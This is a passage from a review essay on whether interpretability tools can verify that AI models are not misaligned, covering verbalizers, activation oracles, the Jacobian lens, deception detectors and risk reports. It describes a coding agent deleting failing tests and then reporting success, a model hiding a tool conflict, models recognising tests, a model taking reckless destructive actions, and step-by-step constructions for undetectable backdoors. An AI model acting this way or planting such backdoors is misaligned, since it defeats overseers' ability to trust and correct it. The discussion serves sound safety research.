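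In a typical successful run, the agent asked the model for a recipe, read descriptions of the activations behind the answer, and found the chocolate in the recipe described as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help because it had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

An investigator who ran 20 independent audits, each with a 12% chance of success, would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one correct answer. But most of the 20 reports would miss the root cause, and the investigator would still have to work out which one was right. When agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, they often found the planted ones almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

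The result also depended partly on features. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. Versions trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. An investigator without that earlier work might have chosen the wrong layer and missed the objective.

It is also unclear how much of the answer came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think training drew out this information. The method is still useful to an auditor, but a sentence about reward models may come partly from the verbalizer's weights rather than from the activation.

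### When the sentences are wrong

The descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model was reading. With a passage on Korean history, for example, a description might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and checking conclusions by other means. Readers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar record for checking a claim that the model wants to mislead a grader.

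Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that training rewards sentences that contain enough information to identify an activation, whether or not they describe it correctly. In an extreme case, the verbalizer could write "sport" for every legal text and "law" for every sports text. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the loss would be as low as if every description were true.

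In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes of roughly this kind in small artificial settings where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on false statements. A separately trained reconstructor relied on them much less, so the code was specific to the original pair. Dingeto also tested a natural language autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model, by replacing specific claims in its descriptions with false ones. Only about 2% of these replacements made the reconstruction detectably worse. The test misses some claims that matter, so this figure is a lower bound, but it suggests that the reconstruction depended mostly on the general gist of the descriptions.

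Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes and found little evidence of them. When they paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. These changes would disrupt a code that depended on exact wording. But a code that used "sport" to mean "law" could survive all of them, because a good translation preserves false statements as well as true ones. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which is some evidence against a thorough code. However, the difference was noisy and appeared only on average.

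More training doesn't reliably fix these problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that standard training made descriptions more useful but also added more unsupported detail. They limited the growth in false detail by making descriptions distinguish between distributions of possible activations instead of reconstructing a single activation.

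Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks with known answers. Early in training, it got better at describing calculations that a model had performed without writing them down. These descriptions then got worse, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

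Bazzani and Mossing also used the method to reveal things that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had picked up from a text but couldn't report. The model guessed a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay. However, Claude Opus 4.8 read only the essay and did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either source. When a concealed fact has left traces in the text, a stronger reader may be able to find it without internal evidence.

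Their method was less successful at explaining why a model gave a wrong answer. They showed the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and tested how well the method could predict whether removing the hint would have changed the answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. This would help explain why Karvonen and colleagues found that neither features nor descriptions improved such predictions.

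### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a test on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An investigator can give the oracle an activation from that model and ask what the word is. The researchers trained the oracle with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text was positive in tone. *Activation Oracles* also describes a task in which the oracle predicts the text just before or after the token that produced the activation.

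That second task creates a problem. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many apparent successes came from recovering and paraphrasing nearby text that an investigator could have read directly. The oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and when the testers asked for details, the oracles confidently gave false ones. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a longer account of the tests, reports some success on tasks similar to those used in training.

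A question can also suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer without getting it from the activation. A verbalizer gets no such question, so an unexpected mention of Russian is stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions changed oracles' scores by around 10%.

An oracle's results also depend on which model it is built from. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports that an oracle built from a fine-tuned model can fail to name the concept that model was trained on, even though a linear probe and an oracle built from the original model could both recover it. An investigator might naturally build the oracle from the suspect model and, when it fails to name the concept, wrongly conclude that the concept is absent.

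### Words a model is ready to produce

The Jacobian lens reads an activation as a ranked list of words. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The researchers measured how a small change to the activation at a given layer affects the model's final layer, both at that token and at later ones. A table of such effects is called a Jacobian. They averaged it over a thousand prompts to remove effects specific to one context, which left a single matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

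lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the model's own table for turning its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The activation tends to make the model output the words with the highest probabilities, now or later.

In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout just before the model answered. When they swapped the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. The lens can also show intermediate steps. While the model copied an unrelated sentence and silently computed 3² − 2, "nine" appeared in the readout, followed by "seven" at later layers.

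During alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" although the model's output contained nothing similar. Removing the directions for those words could bring out malicious behaviour. In a model trained to exploit reward-model biases, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

The main part of the activation that the lens describes accounts for no more than 10% of the activation's variance. That part matters a great deal for what a model can report, but an aim represented outside it could still influence behaviour. The basic lens also handles only concepts that correspond to a single token. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes the lens as a welcome improvement on an older technique, the logit lens, but notes that it shows which concepts are present and reveals little about how the model computes them.

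Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts activations into groups, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

### Estimating a catastrophe from the computation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to do without a human-readable account of a model's internals. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's statement of its plans from June 2026, describes how ARC hopes to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe from the structure of its computation. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. An event that happens once in a hundred million runs usually won't occur in 3,000 tests, but estimating its probability from the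 model's structure wouldn't require observing it.

ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic. It has no precise definition of the term, but its working rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. The statement illustrates this by asking what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, which is an odd number.

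Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and find that 540 are even and 460 are odd. Sampling would give an estimate of 54% even. In a mechanistic estimate, we start by expecting half, because nothing in the way numbers factorise seems to favour either outcome. We also treat each number as independent, so the 1,000 results are evidence about those numbers only. The 80 extra even results therefore move the estimate from 50% to about 50.000004%.

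The same kind of reasoning could estimate the probability of an event nobody has observed. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds in one run out of 10,000. Assuming the conditions are independent, the estimate is one in 100 million. That would be far too low if the conditions tended to occur together. ARC argues that any such connection must have a structural cause, and that someone who found the cause could add it to the estimate as advice.

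For simple networks, ARC has an algorithm that follows the statistics of the inputs from layer to layer and estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. But this holds on average over random weights, and a trained model's weights are far from random. ARC would need to find the structure that training has added, and it says it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial problem of this type. ARC plans to watch the structure form during training, because in the worst case nobody could recover it from the finished weights.

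ARC would also need to describe the inputs a model receives in real use and define good and bad behaviour mathematically. It is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because, in its view, nothing has shaped the world to fool a model's overseers, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so. The statement describes the definition of good behaviour as the most neglected part of the plan.

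### What happens to premise 3

If premise 3 means that investigators need a learned list of features, the auditing result is good evidence against it. Agents discovered an objective by reading sentences, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic data didn't reliably help. The evidence isn't entirely clean, because the researchers had used a feature to find which layer to read. But any method that found the right layer would have worked, so the feature was a useful aid rather than a necessity.

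A defender of features could reply that the sentences still express concepts people can recognise. The Jacobian lens is even closer to feature-level reading, because it has a list of directions, one for each token in the vocabulary, though it avoids the arbitrary labels and random starting points of sparse autoencoders. Premise 3 is more plausible if it requires only that internal evidence be readable in some form, but then it gives developers no reason to prefer features to sentences or words. ARC's plan would undermine even this weaker version, but until it works on a trained language model, it is only a coherent alternative.

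Features may still be useful for checking the newer tools, because they fail in different ways. In one audit, a calculator was rigged to return 492, but Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out 491 in advance. The researchers confirmed this by tracing the features that influenced the answer, including one for numbers ending in 91.

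These results don't count against the claim that some white-box evidence is necessary, because every method that succeeded without a list of features, apart from the comparison of answer probabilities, still used the model's activations. The findings on unspoken suspicion give the claim some support, since the transcripts alone would have suggested that Opus 4.6 rarely recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a tester could ask the model whether a transcript came from an evaluation. But the model might notice clues it had missed the first time, and a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

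## Whether internal evidence can show that misalignment is absent

An investigator who finds signs of a hidden aim inside a model can check them, for instance by putting the model in a situation where the aim should change its answer. If the investigator finds nothing, there is no such check, and the readings are the same whether the model has no hidden aim or the search missed it.

In a May 2025 essay, Nanda agrees with advocates of interpretability that a deceptive model could pass behavioural tests. But he says they tend to trust internal readings without asking whether interpretability tools might also miss a deceptive model. He calls this an isolated demand for rigour, meaning a strict standard that people apply only to evidence they already distrust. He thinks this criticism holds even if models can't deliberately disguise their internal processing.

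### Nanda's reasons for doubt

Some of Nanda's reasons concern the tools. Autoencoders leave part of every activation unexplained, and researchers can misread the features they do find. Nobody knows the correct account of a real model's internals, so researchers judge their progress by substitutes such as reconstruction error and label scores, which can look good even when the model has random weights. Most of the best results also come from toy models or older language models. Nanda expects researchers to solve the problem of scale, but probably by handing much of the work to other language models, which will also make errors. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computation so that a particular tool can't read it.

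Another reason is that models may be only partly interpretable. Nanda thinks they have some clean structure that people can interpret, plus a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. His guess is that deception, like other important capabilities, belongs to the clean part, but he isn't sure. If he is right, a method that explains only the clean part could still cover what matters most. If he is wrong, a method could explain nearly everything a model does and still miss deception.

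The hardest problem for verification is proving that misalignment is absent. Nanda asks whether someone would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out a mechanism for deception. No percentage is enough, because the mechanism could be in the part they don't understand. He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but says we learn little from failing to do so.

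He isn't very confident in all this, since it is a forecast about research. In particular, he says he can't reason well about what huge numbers of AI researchers might achieve, such as inspecting every feature in a long list. His reasons show that internal and behavioural evidence are both partial, not that internal evidence is worse. This is enough to refute the view that looking inside a model is the only reliable way to judge whether it is aligned.

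### Running only the part that people understand

A commenter on the essay suggested a way to avoid having to prove that misalignment is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new system from only that 99.9% and run it in place of the original. The new system would exclude any mechanism for deception in the other 0.1%, and it might be good enough to automate research or supervise the original model.

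Nanda answered that people currently use "understand" too loosely for this to work. An autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has read, because it includes each feature's exact strength as well as its label. Suppose a feature labelled "law" has a strength between 0.8 and 0.9 on legal texts, and exceeds 0.85 when the user seems to be an auditor. A system rebuilt from the labelled features would keep this signal, and later layers could use it, even though someone reading the label would not learn about it.

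He accepted that a stricter definition might fix the problem, though he would still worry about what could emerge from combining many heuristics that each make sense individually. But he mainly doubted whether anyone could reach 99.9%, and he thought the idea might well help if they did.

A strict test would run the model with each part doing only what its description predicts. When Tigges and colleagues simulated disabled neurons this way, they undid only 73% of the recoverable damage. The errors would probably build up if researchers simulated every neuron at once.

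### Checking every feature

The most direct way to rule out a hidden aim would be to list all of a model's features and check each one. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* calls this "enumerative safety", a term it takes from Nanda.

Using a model's internal features to show that misalignment is absent would require a much longer list of features than anyone had when Amodei wrote his 2025 essay. He reports that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If a model contains a billion, a list of 30 million covers at most 3% of them.

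Low coverage matters less if an aim involves many features. If the list has a 3% chance of including each feature, independently of the others, it has a 26% chance of including at least one of ten features behind an aim, and a 95% chance of including at least one of a hundred. But assuming independence is optimistic, because autoencoders tend to miss rare features, and the features behind an aim that matters only in unusual situations may all be rare. The list would then probably miss all of them.

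Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a large company could afford both to label the features and to investigate false leads. Paulo and colleagues reported a cost of $200 per million features, so labeling a billion would cost $200,000. If a reviewer then wrongly flagged one harmless feature in a thousand, investigators would have a million false leads. At a minute each, checking them would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

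It is much less clear what the reviewers should look for. A feature for deception may show only that a model can recognise deception, just as, in the critique's example, a feature that responds to pictures of guns may show only that it can recognise guns. According to the critique, danger lies in how features combine, as the danger of a molecule depends on more than its atoms. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, may consist of features for the date, its location and what its users need, all of which a useful assistant should have. Checking every combination is infeasible, since a billion features form about 500 million billion pairs.

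A misaligned model may also have no incriminating thoughts to find. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher quoted in the critique, points out that a deceptive model needn't be thinking about its deception. It might behave well because cooperating with its overseers is a good general way to gain influence. It would have no more reason to plan a seizure of power than a factory's cleaning robot has to plan for life in a jungle. Someone reading its active features would find no plot, because there wouldn't be one until the opportunity arose. A commenter on Nanda's essay added that a model might harm people without malice, for instance by confining them for what it took to be their own good. A search for hostile intentions would miss that model too.

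These objections are strongest when features are read one by one on ordinary text. They are weaker when someone can work out from the weights how the model would respond to a new opportunity, but doing so requires understanding how the features interact, which a longer list of features wouldn't provide.

### What a clean scan is worth

An inspection can be valuable without checking everything. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that has a high probability of catching a wide range of problems. The value of such a scan depends on what share of misaligned models it catches, how often it wrongly flags an aligned one, and how likely misalignment was before the scan.

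Suppose that 1% of models are misaligned, and that the scan catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of aligned models. Out of 100,000 models, 1,000 are misaligned, and the scan flags 900 of those and misses 100. It also flags 990 of the 99,000 aligned models and clears 98,010. About 0.1% of the 98,110 models with a clean scan are therefore misaligned, compared with about 48% of the 1,890 flagged models.

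The table repeats the calculation for worse scans with the same rate of false alarms.

| Misaligned models the scan catches | Chance of misalignment after a clean scan | Chance of misalignment after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10% | 48% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 34% |
| 10% | 0.91% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |

If 1% of models are misaligned, and a scan flags 10% of those and 1% of aligned models, then an alarm raises the probability that a model is misaligned from 1% to about 9%. This makes the scan useful for finding misalignment. It is almost useless for showing that misalignment is absent, because a clean result lowers the probability only to 0.91%.

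If a method flags a fraction c of misaligned models and a fraction f of aligned ones, an alarm multiplies the odds of misalignment by c/f, and a clean result multiplies them by (1 − c)/(1 − f). An alarm can therefore be strong evidence of misalignment even if the method catches few misaligned models, as long as false alarms are much rarer. A clean result is strong evidence of alignment only if the method misses very few misaligned models.

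If the scan catches 90% of models with planted flaws but only 10% of those with natural flaws, the 10% rate applies to real models.

The 0.1% chance of misalignment in the top row roughly matches the 99.9% that Nanda tentatively takes as highly reliable, but the model was already 99% likely to be aligned before the scan. If one model in ten is misaligned, the same clean scan leaves a 1.1% chance of misalignment. To lower that chance from 10% to 0.1%, the scan would have to catch about 99.1% of misaligned models.

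Showing that a scan is that good takes many test cases. To be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of misaligned models, researchers would have to run it on 29 of them without a miss. For 99.1%, they would need about 330. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and a method that succeeds on one model will probably succeed on others with the same behaviour.

Combining methods helps if they miss different misaligned models. Suppose a behavioural audit has the same error rates as the 90% scan. If their errors are independent, a model that passes both has about a 0.01% chance of being misaligned. If the audit misses exactly the models that the scan misses, the chance stays at 0.1%. Nanda values interpretability as one imperfect layer among several because its errors may have little to do with those of the other layers.

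A clean result also applies only to the weights that investigators scanned. Another commenter on Nanda's essay worried about agents that keep learning after release. Nanda replied that he would expect the tools to stop working only if the extra training took up a sizeable share of the total computing power. But a model that keeps learning could need a new scan even while the tools still work, because a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to give the models in AuditBench their hidden behaviours.

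### Why the catch rate is hard to measure

To measure how often a detector catches deception, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack such examples. They want a detector that recognises strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to bring about some outcome.

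Much deception isn't strategic. A stick insect fools predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player, however, bluffs to change what an opponent thinks, and would play differently against an opponent who couldn't be fooled. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. A detector might catch all instinctive deception and miss strategic deception, or the reverse, because the two may have little in common internally. Researchers can sometimes tell them apart by changing what the other party seems to believe and seeing whether the model adapts, but this takes careful work for every example.

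Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being deceptive. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent who knows of a security breach and has to answer the President's questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as if writing a novel. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone. When they asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to come up in real use, the larger and newer ones rated most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who would write the MASK prompts, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher or an engineer.

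A prompt can also change what a model believes, so an apparent lie may be an honest mistake. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and Gemini then said it was Qwen. After most MASK prompts, Gemini gave up its character as soon as they told it to stop role-playing, but they found it very hard to get it to drop the claim that it was Qwen. They think Gemini had probably come to believe it.

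Errors of this kind can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a benchmark labels 100 transcripts as deceptive, but 60 of them are role-play and only 40 are strategic deception. A detector that flags all of the role-play and four of the strategic cases scores 64%, while a perfect detector of strategic deception scores 40%. Anyone who chose the detector with the higher score would get the one that misses 36 of the 40 cases of strategic deception.

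Researchers have several ways to get better labels, and Smith and colleagues think each is useful but incomplete. Labels taken from a model's written reasoning count every unspoken deception as honest, so a detector that catches one appears to have raised a false alarm. Researchers can also fine-tune a belief into a model and train it to deny the belief, but they must still show that the model holds it. The 13 models that Cooney and colleagues trained in 2026 combine both approaches and are some of the best test cases available. But the catch rates measured on them are for models that write down what they are hiding, and a model that doesn't is harder to label and more worrying.

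Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents that act in complex environments, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says. If a coding agent deletes the tests that failed and then reports that all its tests passed, investigators have better evidence of what it knew than conversation alone would give them. They would still have to establish whether the report was a strategy or a habit that training happened to reward.

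Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee a detector that works on new cases. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack, without any internal component for them, because its search finds each one as the best move in that position. A model's deceptions might similarly have no internal pattern in common. Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, and they think strategic deception should be identifiable in AI, as it is in some animals. They also note that many of the difficulties they describe affect black-box detectors just as much, so the lack of a known catch rate is no reason to prefer behavioural methods. Without that rate, any claim that a clean result leaves only a 0.1% chance of misalignment is doubtful, whether it rests on internal or behavioural evidence.

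### Backdoors that resist inspection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an inspector can have all of a model's weights and still be unable to find a backdoor hidden in them, meaning a secret mechanism that lets whoever planted it control the model's output. The paper's example is a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans.

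In one construction, the contractor uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The contractor adds a component that treats a few minor digits of each application as a signature on the rest, and overrides the bank's decision whenever the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree, even by studying the weights. An inspector might still notice that the model contains a signature checker, because the construction doesn't hide it.

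Another construction hides the backdoor completely. It uses a simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights gᵢ the training procedure draws at random and never changes. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. For an application x, the network computes

score = Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

and approves the loan if the score is positive. The contractor replaces the random gᵢ with numbers that look random but depend on a secret key k. They have the property that adding k to any application shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. With two hidden units, a score of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.3) = 1.3 becomes −1.3, and an approval becomes a refusal.

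Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest one, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are as hard as cryptographers believe. A tool that could reliably certify that any given network has no backdoor would therefore break some of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers.

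This rules out a universal inspection method, but it doesn't show that inspection fails on the models developers train in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues call the hidden-layer result a proof of concept. They haven't shown that the backdoor would survive further training of the hidden weights, and training adjusts nearly all of a language model's weights. The backdoor also requires a saboteur to control the random numbers, which a developer worried about its own model's aims can generate honestly.

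Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can't tamper with the weights or the random numbers, and can only label training examples according to a secret rule about which inputs are triggers. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. Because the attacker also relies on training to install the rule, they can't install one that is too hard to learn from examples.

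Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers. The attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added up the results and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so only one secret position mattered. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models followed this rule on new inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The backdoored models partly memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both they and the defenders did no better than guessing.

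An unintended aim that arises in ordinary training is also learned, and nobody chooses weights to hide it, so there is some reason to doubt that it would be cryptographically hidden. But this goes beyond what Kaneko proved, because the theorem covers rules that are present in the labels, and developers don't label data according to aims they don't want.

In the theorem, the defender also has representative examples of triggers, which an investigator looking for an unknown aim lacks. Kaneko tried to get examples from the backdoored model itself, using a tool that searches for inputs likely to set off the backdoor. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight short strings, although it usually took more examples than when the defender had the true labels. With ten strings, most runs failed. So even without cryptography, the conditions for bad behaviour became harder to find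 as they became more specific.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest making backdoors harmless where detection is impossible. A client could supply the random numbers, or add noise to each input so that small secret changes have no effect. The noise works only if the client knows roughly how large a change the backdoor needs. Neither remedy has an obvious counterpart for a model with an unintended aim, because such a model would need no secret signal from outside.

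### Whether finite evidence can ever be enough

Arvan argues that finite evidence always fits endlessly many misaligned rules. If he is right, verification is impossible even if nobody has hidden anything. In Scientific American, he applies this argument to Anthropic's claim to have mapped a model's mind by isolating millions of concepts, and concludes that the company had not done so.

Part of the argument comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies to language models. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier sum fits both rules, so the record can't show that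 the right answer is 125 rather than 5.

We can check a computer program beyond its record of past answers by running it on 68 and 57 or reading its code. A program for quus, which matches addition only when both numbers are below 57, must contain something that treats 56 and 57 differently. Similarly, a model that will lie once it has power must have something in its weights that responds to having power, even if observing a few activations doesn't reveal it.

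In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the opposite view to Arvan's. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. If they are right, "plus" and "quus" are rival explanations of one network, and researchers can test which fits by looking for the mechanism that singles out 57, though this may be too hard to do in a large model.

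The reply works better for dispositions than for aims. If two descriptions of a model's aim predict the same action in every possible situation, the weights may not determine which is correct. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about human beliefs. If I think I left my keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether I believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. This is not a problem for verification, since nobody needs to rule out an aim that never changes what the model does.

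Engineers already establish facts about far more cases than they could test. A reply to the forum question *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible* gives the example of Intel, which spent $475 million in 1994 on a recall because its Pentium chip sometimes divided numbers wrongly. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take roughly 10²² years. Intel turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design gives the right answer for every input. Arvan's argument, taken at face value, implies that nobody could be sure a chip divides correctly.

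A divider is much easier to verify, a point conceded in the reply. Engineers designed the circuit and can state exactly what it should do, but nobody has an exact specification of telling the truth or of acting as a model's developers intended. Checking a property over every input to an arbitrary neural network is also NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as networks grow. Proof of absence is therefore possible in principle for a well-defined property, but far beyond what anyone can do for the alignment of a large model.

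Arvan also thinks that misalignment is always much more likely than alignment, because misaligned rules vastly outnumber aligned ones. But infinitely many rules can have a small total probability. Suppose we give 99% to a rule that always tells the truth, 0.5% to one that starts lying after one day, 0.25% to one that starts after two days, and keep halving for each extra day. The probabilities of the misaligned rules add up to 1%. After ten days without a lie, their total falls to about 0.001%.

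That fall depends on the rules switching at a date. If the 1% were instead assigned to a rule that switches when the model gains power, ten days or even ten years of honesty without power would leave it at 1%. Only evidence about what the model would do with power could lower it, and a scan provides such evidence only to the extent that it can catch a model that hasn't yet formed its plans.

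## How AI developers use internal evidence in safety claims

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without knowing what share of misaligned models their inspections would catch. In its first scaling policy, in 2023, Anthropic suggested that interpretability might be used to demonstrate from a very capable model's mechanisms that it was unlikely to behave catastrophically, but called this an unsolved research problem. By 2025 Anthropic was instead planning to combine many largely independent lines of defence, including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. It believed that, even without further breakthroughs, these could remove almost all of the risk of unknowingly giving misaligned models of roughly human-expert ability the chance to do severe harm.

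### Anthropic's case that hidden misalignment is very unlikely

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies this approach to Claude Mythos 5 and to Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Anthropic doesn't plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). But an unreleased model can still do damage, for instance by altering the results of safety research inside the company.

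Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a model across a wide range of situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular ones. It argues that unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and gives four reasons.

| Ground | How likely Anthropic considers such misalignment on this ground |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
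| Experience with adversarially designed training | Somewhat unlikely |
| The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment | Unlikely |

Anthropic argues that it trained earlier models in similar ways and never observed severe pervasive misalignment in them. In adversarial experiments, it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, and their misbehaviour wasn't subtle. Anthropic doubts that misalignment on that scale would arise by accident, though the Hugging Face incident has made it less confident. It also considers a model highly unlikely to misbehave in deployment without having done anything similar during training. Anthropic believes that misalignment would have had many opportunities to show up in the alignment assessment, the tests and audits it runs on the model itself, and that the model's recognition of tests doesn't undermine the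 result.

These grounds are not fully independent. Three of them rest on the absence of observed misbehaviour in earlier models, in training and in the assessment, which is evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed misbehaviour. Anthropic therefore argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without being caught. If that claim is wrong, all three grounds become weaker evidence.

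Anthropic makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment. It argues that the expected harm is low, partly because safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe, but not that such misalignment is very unlikely. This caution is sensible because a model that misbehaves only in a few rare situations is the hardest case for every method of inspection. It also means that Anthropic's argument doesn't verify that its models are aligned.

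The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had much the same structure, with one part on expectations based on past models and training and another on the alignment assessment. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests, so the change came from what models had done rather than from a reading of their internals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, keeps the rating at "low".

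### What would remain without internal evidence

This argument uses white-box evidence mainly in the alignment assessment. For example, Anthropic reported in its assessment of Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to further a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. White-box evidence also indirectly supports the argument from earlier models, because Anthropic's confidence in those models rests partly on similar assessments. The arguments from adversarial experiments and from the training process could be made without white-box evidence, since they concern how the models behaved and how Anthropic trained them.

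Most of the case therefore doesn't depend on internal evidence, but losing that evidence would weaken it. As a made-up example, suppose the other three grounds leave a 5% chance of hidden misalignment, and the assessment never flags an aligned model. If the assessment catches 80% of misaligned models with internal evidence and 60% without it, the chance of hidden misalignment after a clean result is about 1% with internal evidence and about 2% without it.

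That comparison assumes Anthropic would still know how good its behavioural tests were. Internal evidence also helps to show when a model has recognised a test, and without it Anthropic might trust tests that no longer work. If the behavioural tests caught only 20% of misaligned models, a clean result would leave a 4% chance that the model is misaligned, hardly better than with no assessment. The main limitations Anthropic lists for its argument include the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes, along with stronger covert capabilities, sudden changes as models grow, and context-dependent misalignment that is harder to find.

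A post on Redwood Research's blog discusses how much anyone can rely on such assessments. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, partly because its assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. The post's author doesn't think current assessments are critical, since models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, a developer can reasonably release such a model based on background expectations. But those expectations depend partly on what the model can't do, so the case for safety has to rely more on the assessment as models become more capable.

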